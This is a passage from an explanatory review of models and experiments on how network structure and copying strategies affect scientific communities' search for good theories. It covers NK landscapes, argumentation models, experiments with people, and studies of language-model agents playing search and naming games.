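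If *K* is 0, the better option for each decision doesn't depend on the other decisions. The landscape then has one peak, however many decisions there are, and anyone who keeps making single improvements will reach it. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing one decision randomly redraws every contribution, so a researcher can't use an approach's quality to predict the quality of its neighbours. An approach is a local peak if it beats all *N* of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1). With 20 decisions, there are 1,048,576 possible approaches and, on average, about 50,000 peaks. A landscape with many peaks is called rugged, and the ruggedness comes from the dependence between decisions.

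### Fast networks and slow ones

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman compared networks that spread information quickly with networks that spread it slowly. Each simulated person copied her most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than she was, and otherwise tried changing one decision. On rugged landscapes, the complete network, where everyone could see everyone else, did better in the short run because the best approach found so far soon reached everyone. People who saw only their nearest neighbours did better in the long run, because different parts of their network kept improving different approaches. Smaldino and colleagues note that dense networks were the most effective on simple landscapes.

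Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, used a simpler landscape, a line on which each point is a hypothesis, such as a possible dose of a drug. A wide hump rises to a success rate of 0.85, and a narrow spike, covering a tenth of the line, rises to 0.95. They call a landscape more "fiendish" when the best of a given number of random points is more likely to be one from which climbing doesn't lead to the highest peak. An exponent in their formulas controls how fiendish the landscape is.

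In the model, fifty researchers start at random points in a space of hypotheses. In each round, a researcher moves about halfway towards her neighbours' best hypothesis if it beats her own. She never experiments alone, so she finds new hypotheses only while moving towards a neighbour's.

On average, five of the fifty researchers start somewhere on the spike, and the chance that nobody does is only about 0.5%. But those who start low on the spike get worse results than researchers near the top of the hump. In a complete network, they see the better results at once and leave the spike. In a ring, a researcher on the spike may be doing better than both her neighbours, who then move towards her and may land higher up.

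| Position of the spike | Exponent | Ring finds the spike | Complete network finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off centre | 2 | over 70% of runs | just over 20% |
| Off centre | 3 | 60% | 18% |
| In the centre | 2 | over 95% | just over 25% |
| On a line joined into a loop | 1.5 | about 60% | about 32% |

The ring did better in all these cases, but the size of its advantage varied widely. A spike in the centre lies between the two best parts of the hump, so researchers moving from one part to the other tend to land near it. Moving the spike also changed how some of the other networks ranked. A funder would need to know a good deal about an unsolved problem to predict how much a sparse network would help.

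The ring was also the slowest to reach agreement. Further simulations placed 1,000 researchers in networks ranging from regular rings to random ones, with about ten links per person. The time to agreement closely followed the average number of steps between two people in the network, but the success rate did not. With that many starting points, the shape of a fairly sparse network made little difference to success, and researchers found the spike in more than 90% of runs on every network.

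### Copying the best or copying the most common

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed that which network performs better depends on how people copy each other. They simulated 100 people on landscapes with 15 decisions, using ten networks and 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. In each round, a person looked at a few of her contacts and identified either the most successful approach or the most common one. She adopted it only if it was better than her own, and otherwise tried a single change to her own approach.

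On rugged landscapes, slow networks did better when people copied the most successful approach, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but fast networks did better when people copied the most common one. When people sampled three contacts, copying the most common approach also gave better final results than copying the most successful one in every network. On the simplest landscape, everyone eventually found the best approach, and those who copied the most successful person found it soonest.

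Copying the majority preserves exploration partly because at first there is no majority to copy. Fifteen decisions allow 32,768 approaches, so at the start almost everyone has a different one. A person who samples three contacts then finds no most common approach and works on her own. Suppose that later a tenth of her contacts are using an approach better than any other around her. If she copies the most successful of three contacts, she has about a 27% chance of picking it up in a given round. If she adopts it only when at least two of the three use it, her chance is about 3%. People who copy this cautiously can keep exploring even in a fast network, because a new approach spreads widely only after several people have taken it up.

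Unlike Weatherall and O'Connor's conformists, the people in Barkoczi and Galesic's model never switch to an approach worse than their own. The model's result might explain why fast networks did better in one laboratory experiment, since the subjects seemed to prefer popular solutions (a later section covers such experiments).

### Mavericks and followers

If copying narrows the search, a community might do better with a few members who don't copy. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argued this in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), using a grid of 101 by 101 approaches with two hills. Their "followers" preferred approaches that others had tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that a few mavericks greatly improved a community's search, partly by leading followers to better approaches.

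Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced much of this benefit to programming errors. The code moved followers to a visited square if it was at least as good as their own, when it should have required a better one. On flat ground, followers therefore stepped back and forth between two squares. No group of ten followers found both peaks in the original simulations, but 79% did after the error was corrected.

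Mavericks no longer helped the corrected followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable ground by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed community still covered more ground, but only because the mavericks explored some of it. Alexander and colleagues argue that this model fails to show that diverse strategies help a community, though they don't deny that such strategies can help. They also argue that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists cannot see.

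### Adding advice from an AI system

Researchers can now also take advice from AI systems, which may give everyone the same advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) adds such a system to an NK model with 100 researchers and 20 decisions. Ten of the decisions are computational, such as how to analyse data, and the AI system can advise only on those. A researcher working alone can change only the decisions within her expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20.

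In the main simulations, a researcher spends 10% of her rounds looking at her neighbours' approaches, and copies the best one if it is better than her own. She divides the remaining rounds between asking the AI system and trying a change of her own. If she asks in half of those, she spends 45% of all rounds on each. When the AI system's advice is useless, she has used up that round without improving her approach.

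The simplest system recommends the ten computational decisions of the most successful researcher in the community. Everyone can then copy those decisions, but they are only half of what made the approach work. In the drug example, suppose the best team uses all three new methods and the system can advise on screening and dosing but not on tissue. It would recommend that team A adopt computer screening and a calculated dose. Team A still tests on mice, so its quality would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. It therefore rejects the advice and has wasted a round.

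How often this happens depends on modularity, which Fazelpour and colleagues define for each half of the decisions as

ρ = dependencies within the half / all dependencies of its decisions.

Each decision counts as depending on itself, so with *K* = 9 it has ten dependencies. At ρ = 0.8, an average of eight are in the same half as the decision and two are in the other. At 0.8 or above, low to moderate use of the system improved the community's final results. At 0.7 or below, the system made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. Moving an average of one dependency per decision to the other half was therefore enough to remove most of the benefit.

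To measure diversity, Fazelpour and colleagues counted the decisions on which two researchers differed, averaged this count over all pairs and summed the averages over the run. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25% on average. The reduction was larger on highly modular problems, where the advice helped. Lower diversity therefore doesn't by itself indicate harm, since a community also becomes less diverse when it agrees on something good.

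The harm can also take time to appear. Communities gained substantially from uniform advice in the first tenth of the rounds, whether each researcher could explore 5 decisions or 15. By the end, communities with narrow expertise still had a small gain, but those with broad expertise often did worse than they would have without AI. A community with broad expertise could therefore adopt the system because of its early results and end up worse off.

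Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Random advice.** The system recommends the computational decisions of someone chosen at random from the most successful tenth of researchers. This still helped only on highly modular problems, because the advice continued to ignore each researcher's other decisions.
- **Personalized advice.** The system finds the one computational decision that each researcher would gain most by changing. This helped on a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it maintained diversity or slightly increased it. It helped more when researchers spent their own time on the decisions that the system could not advise on.

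Another variant suggests that personalization helped because the advice fitted the researcher's other decisions. Like the uniform system, this one copied all ten computational decisions from a colleague, but it chose the colleague whose decisions would work best for the researcher asking. It did substantially better than the uniform system.

The case for personalized advice depends on the generous assumption that the system can predict exactly how good each change will be before anyone tries it. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But researchers in the model recognize bad advice at once, so they lose only one round. Real researchers might follow bad advice for years, particularly on questions outside their expertise. The 25% figure is for these simulated communities and isn't an estimate of how far AI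 has narrowed real science.

### How the problem differs from a choice between two theories

In both landscape models and two-theory models, the difficulty of the problem matters, and fast copying early on can end the search too soon. Their results differ on the hardest problems. In Rosenstock and colleagues' two-theory simulations, the sparse network's advantage was larger where agreement took longer. Grim and colleagues found that the gap between networks narrowed on the hardest landscapes, where even the ring network usually missed the spike.

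Researchers also fail for different reasons in the two kinds of model. Zollman's researchers give up the better theory because of unlucky results, so larger trials would protect them. The landscape models in this section mostly let people observe quality without error, so larger trials would not help team A. In Zollman's models, links also lead people to hold similar beliefs because they see the same data. On a landscape, someone can study every colleague's approach without harm as long as she doesn't drop her own too soon. The success of slow networks on landscapes is therefore direct evidence about the dangers of copying but only indirect evidence about the dangers of sharing data.

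Recovery is also harder on a landscape. With two theories, researchers who occasionally try the neglected one will eventually learn that it is better. But no single change would improve Team A's approach. The team has to adopt computer screening and human tissue together, which would raise its quality to 0.70. Adding a calculated dose would then raise it to 0.90. With three decisions there are three pairs to test, but with 20 there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Once everyone has moved to the same local peak, small experiments may never lead them to a better approach.

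## When researchers exchange arguments and hold several theories

In Zollman's bandit model, researchers only add each new result to a running total. Counting successes this way suits a drug trial better than a dispute over whether the continents move. When a geologist hears an objection to her theory, how much it changes her opinion should depend on whether she can answer it, and if she can't, she may spend the next year looking for a reply. She can also work out what the rival theory predicts without believing it. Other models represent the objections and replies, or let each researcher keep two theories in mind.

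### Theories made of arguments

In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) treat a theory as a set of arguments, each representing a hypothesis that scientists can investigate. An argument in one theory can attack an argument in another. An argument is defended if nothing attacks it, or if defended arguments in its own theory attack all of its attackers.

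For example, the calculation that no force could move the continents attacked the claim that they had moved. If a supporter of drift replies that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry the continents, the claim is defended again. If an opponent then shows that the rock is too stiff to flow, and nobody has an answer, both the claim and the reply are undefended.

*Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how a single attack can change the ranking of theories. A researcher knows of three theories, and the only defended argument belongs to the first. She then discovers that an argument in the second theory attacks it. The second theory's three arguments can now defend one another against every objection, so its score rises from zero to three, while the first theory's falls from one to zero. A researcher who misses one attack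 can therefore rank the theories in the wrong order, whereas missing one batch of results in Zollman's model makes a researcher's estimate slightly less accurate.

In the main simulations, each of three theories has 85 arguments, which researchers discover as they explore. An argument takes 30 simulated days to investigate fully, so one person would need 2,550 days to investigate a whole theory. The best theory has a defence against every attack, but researchers may not have found all the defences yet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can therefore accept an argument because they don't know of an attack on it, or reject one because they don't know of its defence.

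Once a week, each researcher counts the defended arguments she knows in each theory. She switches theories if her count for her current theory stays below 90% of her count for the leading theory for long enough. She belongs to a team of up to five people who share everything they know. She sometimes also hears about recent findings from someone in another team, which takes a day away from her research.

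### Keeping quiet about objections

Borg and colleagues compared honest researchers, who tell other teams everything they have recently found out about their theory, with deceptive ones, who leave out the attacks on it. Suppose a researcher has found ten arguments for her theory and unanswered attacks on six of them. Her colleagues will count four defended arguments if she reports honestly and ten if she leaves out the attacks. Honest communities were clearly more successful than deceptive ones and only slightly slower.

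These simulations used two standards of success. The strict one, which most network models use, requires everyone to end up on the best theory. The weaker one requires only that the best theory have at least as many researchers as any rival. It suits people who think a field benefits from having several active theories, but it would also count 30 researchers split evenly among three theories as a success, even if none of them could tell which theory was best.

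The first version of the model used only the weaker standard and included teams whose members worked on different theories. When teams didn't communicate with each other, mixed teams were much more successful than teams whose members all started on the same theory. Mixed teams also did about equally well whether they shared attacks with outsiders or hid them, presumably because they still discussed the attacks among themselves. These results come from only 100 runs per setting; the later study used 10,000 but tested only teams that started on a single theory.

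### More communication usually helped

Borg and colleagues varied a researcher's weekly chance of exchanging findings with another team from 30% to 100%. This made little difference in communities of up to 20 researchers. Honest communities of 30 or more did better by both standards when they communicated more, and took hardly any longer. There was no Zollman effect, even when the best theory had a fairly strong rival. Communicating less saved time only when each exchange took up three days of research instead of one.

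Full agreement on the best theory was most common in communities of about 20 or 30, and less common in communities of 70 or 100. Borg and colleagues suggest that information circulated less well in the larger communities because the teams stayed the same size. In a variant where communication increased with community size, large, well-connected communities did better than small ones.

Hearing from one outsider a week is still far less contact than Zollman's complete network provides. The variant offers a closer comparison, since it linked the teams in a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. Among honest researchers, the complete network tended to do best. But when researchers hid attacks on their own theories, denser networks of up to 70 people did worse by the weaker standard, possibly because one-sided reports drew everyone to a popular theory too soon. Zollman summarizes this work as showing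 that the value of communication depends partly on whether people will share arguments against their own position.

Sharing helps here because researchers go wrong when they are missing information, rather than when they get unlucky results, as in Zollman's model. Any attack that someone discovers is real, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone has found an answer to it.

Exchanging objections and replies may matter less than one would expect. Researchers in the model look for a defence when they discover an attack on their current argument, but Borg and colleagues found that removing this behaviour hardly changed the results. The model also assumes that everyone who has studied an attack agrees that it succeeds, whereas researchers in a field without decisive experiments may disagree about this for years.

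### Does diversity cause the success?

In 2019, the same modellers used the argumentation model to ask whether communities succeeded because of transient diversity. They compared four rules for choosing between theories. To see how the rules differ, suppose an older theory has 20 known arguments, 15 of them defended, and a newer one has six, three of them defended.

| A researcher prefers the theory with | Older theory | Newer theory | Her choice |
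|---|---|---|---|
| The most defended arguments | 15 | 3 | Older |
| The fewest undefended arguments | 5 | 3 | Newer |
| The smallest share of undefended arguments | 25% | 50% | Older |
| The lowest product of undefended and known arguments | 100 | 18 | Newer |

Under the last rule, researchers tolerate more problems in a young theory than in a well-developed one. The first rule, which the earlier simulations used, gave the worst results in every network. Researchers who followed the other three rules changed theories more often, so they learned more about each theory before the simulation ended.

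The modellers also tested more cautious researchers, who switched theories only after a rival theory had been clearly better for some time. Caution kept communities divided for much longer. It made them more successful only in the complete network under the first rule, and the improvement was slight on harder problems. Under the other three rules, caution slowed communities down without making them more successful.

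The modellers also compared how long communities stayed divided with how often they succeeded, and found no consistent pattern. Under the first rule, on harder problems, success was most common in communities divided less than 10% of the time and in those divided 70% to 80% of the time. Under the third rule, success became gradually less common as disagreement lasted longer. These correlations are weak evidence about causes. For instance, a community that never agrees is as divided as possible and fails by the strict standard, whatever the reason for its disagreement.

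The experiment on caution is better evidence, because the modellers prolonged the disagreement themselves and could observe the effect. It counts against the bolder claim of Smaldino and colleagues, that prolonging diversity always improves the final answer. It doesn't show that a community can do without testing the rival theories, because researchers who keep moving between theories can test them all even if the community is never divided for long. But switching theories carries no penalty in this model, and for a real laboratory it usually does.

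### Belief within a theory and support for it

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, separate two things that a researcher can be unsure about. She may be unsure what values to expect if a theory is true, and she may be unsure which theory to favour. Their "pluralist" agents therefore keep a set of estimates within each theory and a separate weight for each theory. If *a*ₖ is the support that theory *k* has accumulated, its weight is

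e^(*a*ₖ) / Σ e^(*a*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the theories. After each observation, an agent adds to *a*ₖ the logarithm of the probability that theory *k* gave to that observation. Only then does she adjust her estimates within the theory. A theory therefore gets little credit for an observation that she can fit into it only afterwards.

In the example, both theories of combustion predict how much of a substance burns, how much gas it takes up and how the mass of the solid changes. On an arbitrary scale, both predict 1 for the first two, but the phlogiston theory predicts a mass change of −1 and the oxygen theory predicts +1. After each round, the estimates within each theory move part of the way back to these starting values, which represent the theory's basic commitments. Without this pull, agents could adjust the phlogiston theory until it predicted a gain in mass as well as the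 oxygen theory did.

In the first experiment, 16 agents saw all three quantities and communicated with everyone. For the first 80 rounds the solid lost mass, and the agents came to favour phlogiston. The solid then began to gain mass. The agents switched to the oxygen theory only after a delay, because the new observations first had to outweigh the earlier evidence for phlogiston.

Each agent became less certain during the change and then confident again, which Hallgren and colleagues compare to a crisis in science. But with only two theories, anyone who moves gradually from one to the other must pass through uncertainty. The contrast with "monist" agents, who have only one set of estimates, is more informative. These agents would revise the expected mass change from negative to positive, but their beliefs would not show that they had replaced one explanation with another.

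### Groups that see different data

In a separate experiment, the solid gained mass throughout. Eight agents observed only the gas uptake and eight observed only the change in mass. All shared their estimates within each theory, giving the other group 5% of the weight. The mass observers came to favour the oxygen theory, but the gas observers favoured phlogiston. When the agents also shared their support for each theory, both groups favoured oxygen, even though each agent's support moved only 2% of the way towards the weighted average in each round.

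The gas observers' preference for phlogiston seems to rest on a slight difference in precision. Both theories predict the same average gas uptake, but in the equations the phlogiston theory's prediction starts with a variance of 0.82, against 0.86 for the oxygen theory. This gives phlogiston a tiny advantage in each round, which accumulates. The mass observers had much stronger evidence, so their support for oxygen outweighed the gas observers' support for phlogiston. Sharing support worked because the more confident group was also better informed. A group that was confident for bad reasons could have misled the other in the same way.

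In a third experiment with 24 agents, the evidence changed at round 80. After that, four agents still received clear evidence about everything, while the other twenty received only weak evidence about gas and mass. When agents shared their support, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they also shared their estimates, they switched sooner and made better predictions.

When the twenty shared only estimates, they switched more slowly than if they hadn't communicated, although their predictions improved a little. A likely reason is that the well-informed agents' estimates also corrected the phlogiston theory's predictions, so the others had less reason to give it up.

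None of these experiments tests whether holding several theories prevents premature consensus. The agents don't choose what to investigate, so misleading early results can't lead them to stop testing the better option, as can happen in Zollman's model.

### Fields that rely on argument

The argumentation model suggests that fields where researchers judge work mainly by argument, as in much conceptual work on AI safety, should make objections and replies easy to find, because someone who has missed a reply may dismiss the better theory. These fields should also credit people for reporting problems with their own views. If researchers are swayed by how many arguments for a theory have survived criticism, they will tend to favour whichever theory has had the most people working on it.

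Hallgren and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should say which theory they favour, as well as what each theory predicts. But sharing a verdict without reasons can mislead a group. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, simulated ten agents who told their neighbours only whether they believed a hypothesis. Each agent treated every report as new evidence, and groups often agreed on the wrong answer even though the evidence favoured the right one. Suppose a single test is right 60% of the time, so a favourable result multiplies an agent's odds on the hypothesis by 1.5. If she gets a favourable result but eight neighbours say "no" in the same round, her odds fall by a factor of about 17. When the neighbours say "no" again in the next round, she counts their answers as new evidence again.

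The agents in Hallgren and colleagues' model avoid this because they share how strongly they support each theory and move towards an average, without counting each verdict as a new observation. They also base their support on how well each theory predicted what they saw. In a field whose theories make few testable predictions, researchers would have little such evidence to share, and by exchanging their levels of support they would mostly pass on the opinions they started with.

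## Experiments with people and with language models

Simulated researchers copy, explore and update by rules the modeller sets. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter controls only who sees whose results, and the participants decide how to respond. Most of these experiments have groups search a landscape of possible solutions, and their results conflict on whether sparse networks help.

### Searching for the best answer

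In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, which the guesser's neighbours in the network could also see. People tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different guess was worth just as much. Networks made of local cliques did better on problems that called for broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. Goldstone and colleagues' *Learning along with others* (2013) reports that the best network depends systematically on how hard the search problem is, with harder problems favouring networks that preserve local neighbourhoods.

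Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got a different result in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). Groups of 16 people searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each person saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. They compared eight networks that had the same number of links but different average distances between people, from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups in the networks with shorter distances earned more, even on complex maps, which is the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's simulations had predicted.

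*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games and again found lower payoffs in networks with longer paths. The average payoff fell by 4.65 points for each extra step between people, or nearly eight points from the shortest-path network to the longest. The p-value was 0.010 when each game counted as a separate observation, but 0.082 when the games were averaged by network, which leaves only eight data points. All eight networks had a density of 0.2, so the experiment did not test whether removing links helps.

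Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, varied the number of links between participants. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them prediction problems, such as forecasting a company's weekly sales. For the sales problem, participants chose which of 14 variables to include in a model, giving 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, one group worked in a complete network and another worked on the same problem in a ring where each person saw four neighbours. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of 20. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

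After the first round, the average model in the complete networks was 69% better than the average model in the rings. By the end, the rings had won all eight trials, on both the best model found and the average. If the network made no difference, one side would win all eight less than 1% of the time. Four of the ring groups found the best possible model, and none of the complete networks did.

People in the ring and complete networks explored equally often, but the ring groups tried 36% more distinct models. In the complete networks, 64% of participants copied the best available model straight away and then explored from the same starting point.

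The design favoured this outcome in two ways. If a participant tried a worse model, the software put her back on her previous one, so nobody could work through worse models to reach a better one. Participants in the complete network also saw only the four best models in their group, while those in the ring saw four neighbours' models, good or bad. Brackbill and Centola chose the first feature to match the assumptions of Lazer and Friedman's model. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that that model's prediction holds when people have to search as it assumes, but weaker evidence about people who can search however they like.

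### Groups that meet occasionally

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had people invent a remedy for a virtual virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time from an initial set of six. One good combination unlocked a new ingredient that led to a series of improvements, A1, A2 and A3. Another led to a separate series, B1, B2 and B3. To go further, a group needed both A3 and B3.

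Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports 144 players, which makes 24 groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players occasionally moved between pairs from trial 36 onward.

| Share of groups that discovered | Fully connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
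| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

With 12 groups in each condition, 58% is seven groups. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they produced their best remedies after only 35 trials on average. Once a group had improved one series, starting on the other meant accepting lower scores for a while, which few players did. Isolation did not help three of the groups made up of pairs, because all three pairs in each happened to develop the same series and had nothing to combine when they met.

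*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, also found that partly connected groups progressed faster. But in the remedy task, neither series was better. The fully connected groups failed because they needed both series but developed only one, which is a different mistake from agreeing on an inferior theory.

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied when people communicated and kept the network the same. People in groups of three had 17 attempts at each map to find the shortest route through 25 cities. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every attempt, in some after every third attempt, and in some never.

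| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Distinct routes tried per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Compared with people working alone, they had a better average route but did not find the shortest one significantly more often. Even the person with the best route in a group gained from seeing the others' routes after a break, because those routes were worse overall but often contained correct stretches that the best one lacked.

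The advantage disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with one click. People then explored less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. A person's own past success can apparently narrow their search much as a colleague's can. One of the researchers called the task "very stylized" in a Boston University interview, *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*.

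Timing also mattered in *Copy or collaborate?*, which simulated agents that could copy old solutions and work together on new ones. When the agents collaborated for at least one round before they began copying, fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line.

### Estimates and questions with two answers

Other experiments ask people to estimate a quantity or choose between two answers. In *The kind of group you want to belong to* (2015), Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson compared a complete network with a small-world network, in which people communicate mostly with near neighbours but a few links reach further. The small-world groups were more accurate in both experiments.

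They explained this with an equation for the average of a group's estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people estimate 80 and 130. Their errors are 20 and 30, but their average, 105, is off by only 5. If they talk and each moves 20 towards the other, to 100 and 110, both become more accurate but their average is still 105. If the second person instead adopts the first one's estimate, the average falls to 80. Communication therefore improves a group's average only if the reduction in individual errors outweighs the loss of variety among the estimates.

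Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2022) studied how people in a network answer a question with two possible answers. Each person received one private clue and then, in each round, saw only her neighbours' current best guesses. In theory, under mild assumptions, a large network of people who reason perfectly, and know that the others do too, should nearly always find the right answer. As in the marble game, the difficulty is that people have to infer the evidence behind their neighbours' guesses from the guesses alone.

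### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks may help explain Mason and Watts's result. Sparse networks helped in the two tasks where people stuck on a poor solution could not easily reach a better one. In the remedy task, switching away from the current series of improvements soon became unprofitable, and in the statistics task, participants working on their own could change only one variable at a time. By contrast, Derex and Boyd point out that a player on Mason and Watts's map could jump from any position to any other, so a group on a low peak might find a higher one in a single move.

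People also copied differently in the two tasks. Mason and Watts attributed their result to partial and noisy copying, which kept their groups diverse even when information travelled fast. Their data support this explanation, since about 54% of choices were close to a neighbour's previous choice, and players were still an average of ten squares apart on the map in the last round. In the statistics task, by contrast, participants had to copy a whole model or nothing. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic could produce either result by changing whom people copied.

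The results also depend on how long the task lasts and how experimenters score it. Mason and Watts looked at total payoffs over the whole game, which reward a group for finding a good answer early. Brackbill and Centola emphasized the quality of the final models. If they had stopped after one round, they would have reported that complete networks do better.

### What a test of Zollman's model would need

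None of these experiments tests the problem that Zollman's researchers face. In the search tasks, a score shows exactly how good an answer is, so nobody abandons a good answer because of bad luck. People in the estimation tasks and the two-answer question start with all the evidence they will ever have, so losing interest in a theory cannot reduce the evidence they get about it. A direct test would give people a bandit problem, show them only their own and their neighbours' results, and compare dense networks with sparse ones.

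Such a test would need many people and many rounds. Even on Zollman's hard problem, the two networks' success rates differ by only about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 156 groups of ten for each network, or more than 3,000 people. With average luck, a member of a cycle who starts undecided and sees three batches per round would need about 380 rounds to reach a credence of 0.9999, the level at which Zollman's runs ended. The search experiments gave people between 15 and 72 attempts.

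An experimenter could save money by choosing a setting with a larger expected difference. But real participants might occasionally try the less promising option out of curiosity, which would protect the dense network from premature consensus too. A null result could then mean either that people explore more than Zollman assumed or that the experiment was too small.

### Language models looking for a peak

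Groups of AI agents are much cheaper to study than groups of people. In July 2026, He and colleagues had large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, play Mason and Watts's game. Sixteen copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b filled the positions in each of the eight original networks. Each group played on 60 new maps spanning three levels of difficulty, for a total of 480 games per version of the agents.

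With the standard instructions, the network made no detectable difference. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, the agent began at the exact centre of the map, so the group spent its first rounds spreading out from a single point. He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first position at random, which raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. With that sentence added, payoffs also fell by 1.37 points for each extra step between agents, a network effect in the same direction as the human one. Across the eight networks, that amounts to about 2.3 points, a quarter of the gain from the added sentence.

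| | Standard instructions | Random start | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Correlation between an individual's copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Games in which the group nearly or fully reached the top, by map difficulty | 25–54% | 62–76% | not comparable |

The agents copied more than people did, but their copying was less related to success. By the last round the agents were only two or three squares apart and the network no longer affected their payoffs, so the advantage of short paths came entirely from the earlier rounds. He and colleagues found no sign that sparse networks did better on the harder maps.

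The results fit the earlier point that a large group offers less protection if its members start out thinking alike. Sixteen copies of one model with identical instructions are an extreme case, and a single sentence made them more varied. A group of different models might not need that sentence, but He and colleagues did not test such a group.

The main limitation of this game, as of the human search experiments, is that each position has a fixed payoff that an agent learns by trying it once. Bandit problems might be more revealing. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models did not reliably explore in such problems without help from the prompt. This behavior is close to the myopic choice that Zollman assumed, so groups of these models might show the Zollman effect more clearly than groups of people would.

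### Language models agreeing on a word

Two other studies from 2026 used the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word. No word is better than another, so a group cannot settle too early on a worse one. The studies show how agreement spreads and how easily a minority can overturn it, but not whether a group finds the truth.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games on the same eight networks, with 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as agents. In each round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how long the number of letters in use took to settle, whether or not the agents had agreed on just one.

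| Interactions remembered | Rounds to settle, networks with short paths | Rounds to settle, clustered networks with long paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory slowed the compact networks and sped up the clustered ones. But the clustered networks settled with more letters still in use, because each neighbourhood had agreed on its own letter. Agents in the clustered networks matched their partners about 90% of the time or more, so looking only at pairs would have hidden how divided the group was. Agents that linked different neighbourhoods did worst, since they kept meeting partners with conflicting habits.

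*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) studied populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Querying a language model for every choice would have cost too much at that scale, so the study used records of how likely each of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to pick each of two words after any sequence of five interactions.

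For three of the four models, agreement came fastest in the complete network and slowest in a random network where each agent had four links. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, for QwQ-32B with one pair of words. With 16 links per agent, QwQ-32B never took more than 1.8 times as long as in the complete network, so a tiny fraction of the complete network's links provided most of its speed.

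Sparse networks sometimes changed the outcome as well. When agents based on Llama had to choose between "young" and "old", complete networks never reached agreement, while the four-link networks always did. The agents again failed to agree when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, so agreement depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. With GPT-4o, complete networks of 10,000 agents always settled on "she" over "he", but 95% of the four-link networks settled on "he".

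Passaro and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an agreement. They started 10,000 agents on one word, made some of them use the other word permanently, and looked for the smallest share that converted the population in half the runs. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the typical share depended heavily on where the stubborn agents were:

| Position of the stubborn agents | Median share needed |
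|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% |
| At random | 16% |
| Among the least connected agents | 35% |

The hubs have much the same influence as Bala and Goyal's Royal Family. When the stubborn agents were placed at random, the population's preferred word was also harder to overturn in complete networks than in sparse ones for most of the models. With Phi-4, for example, overturning it took 29% of the agents in a complete network and 13% in a four-link network. Llama showed the reverse, at 24% and 31%. Passaro and colleagues cite an experiment with human groups in which the share was about 25%.

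All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues note that language models' behaviour changes substantially between generations. Llama already differs too much from the other three for a single figure to describe how vulnerable AI populations are.

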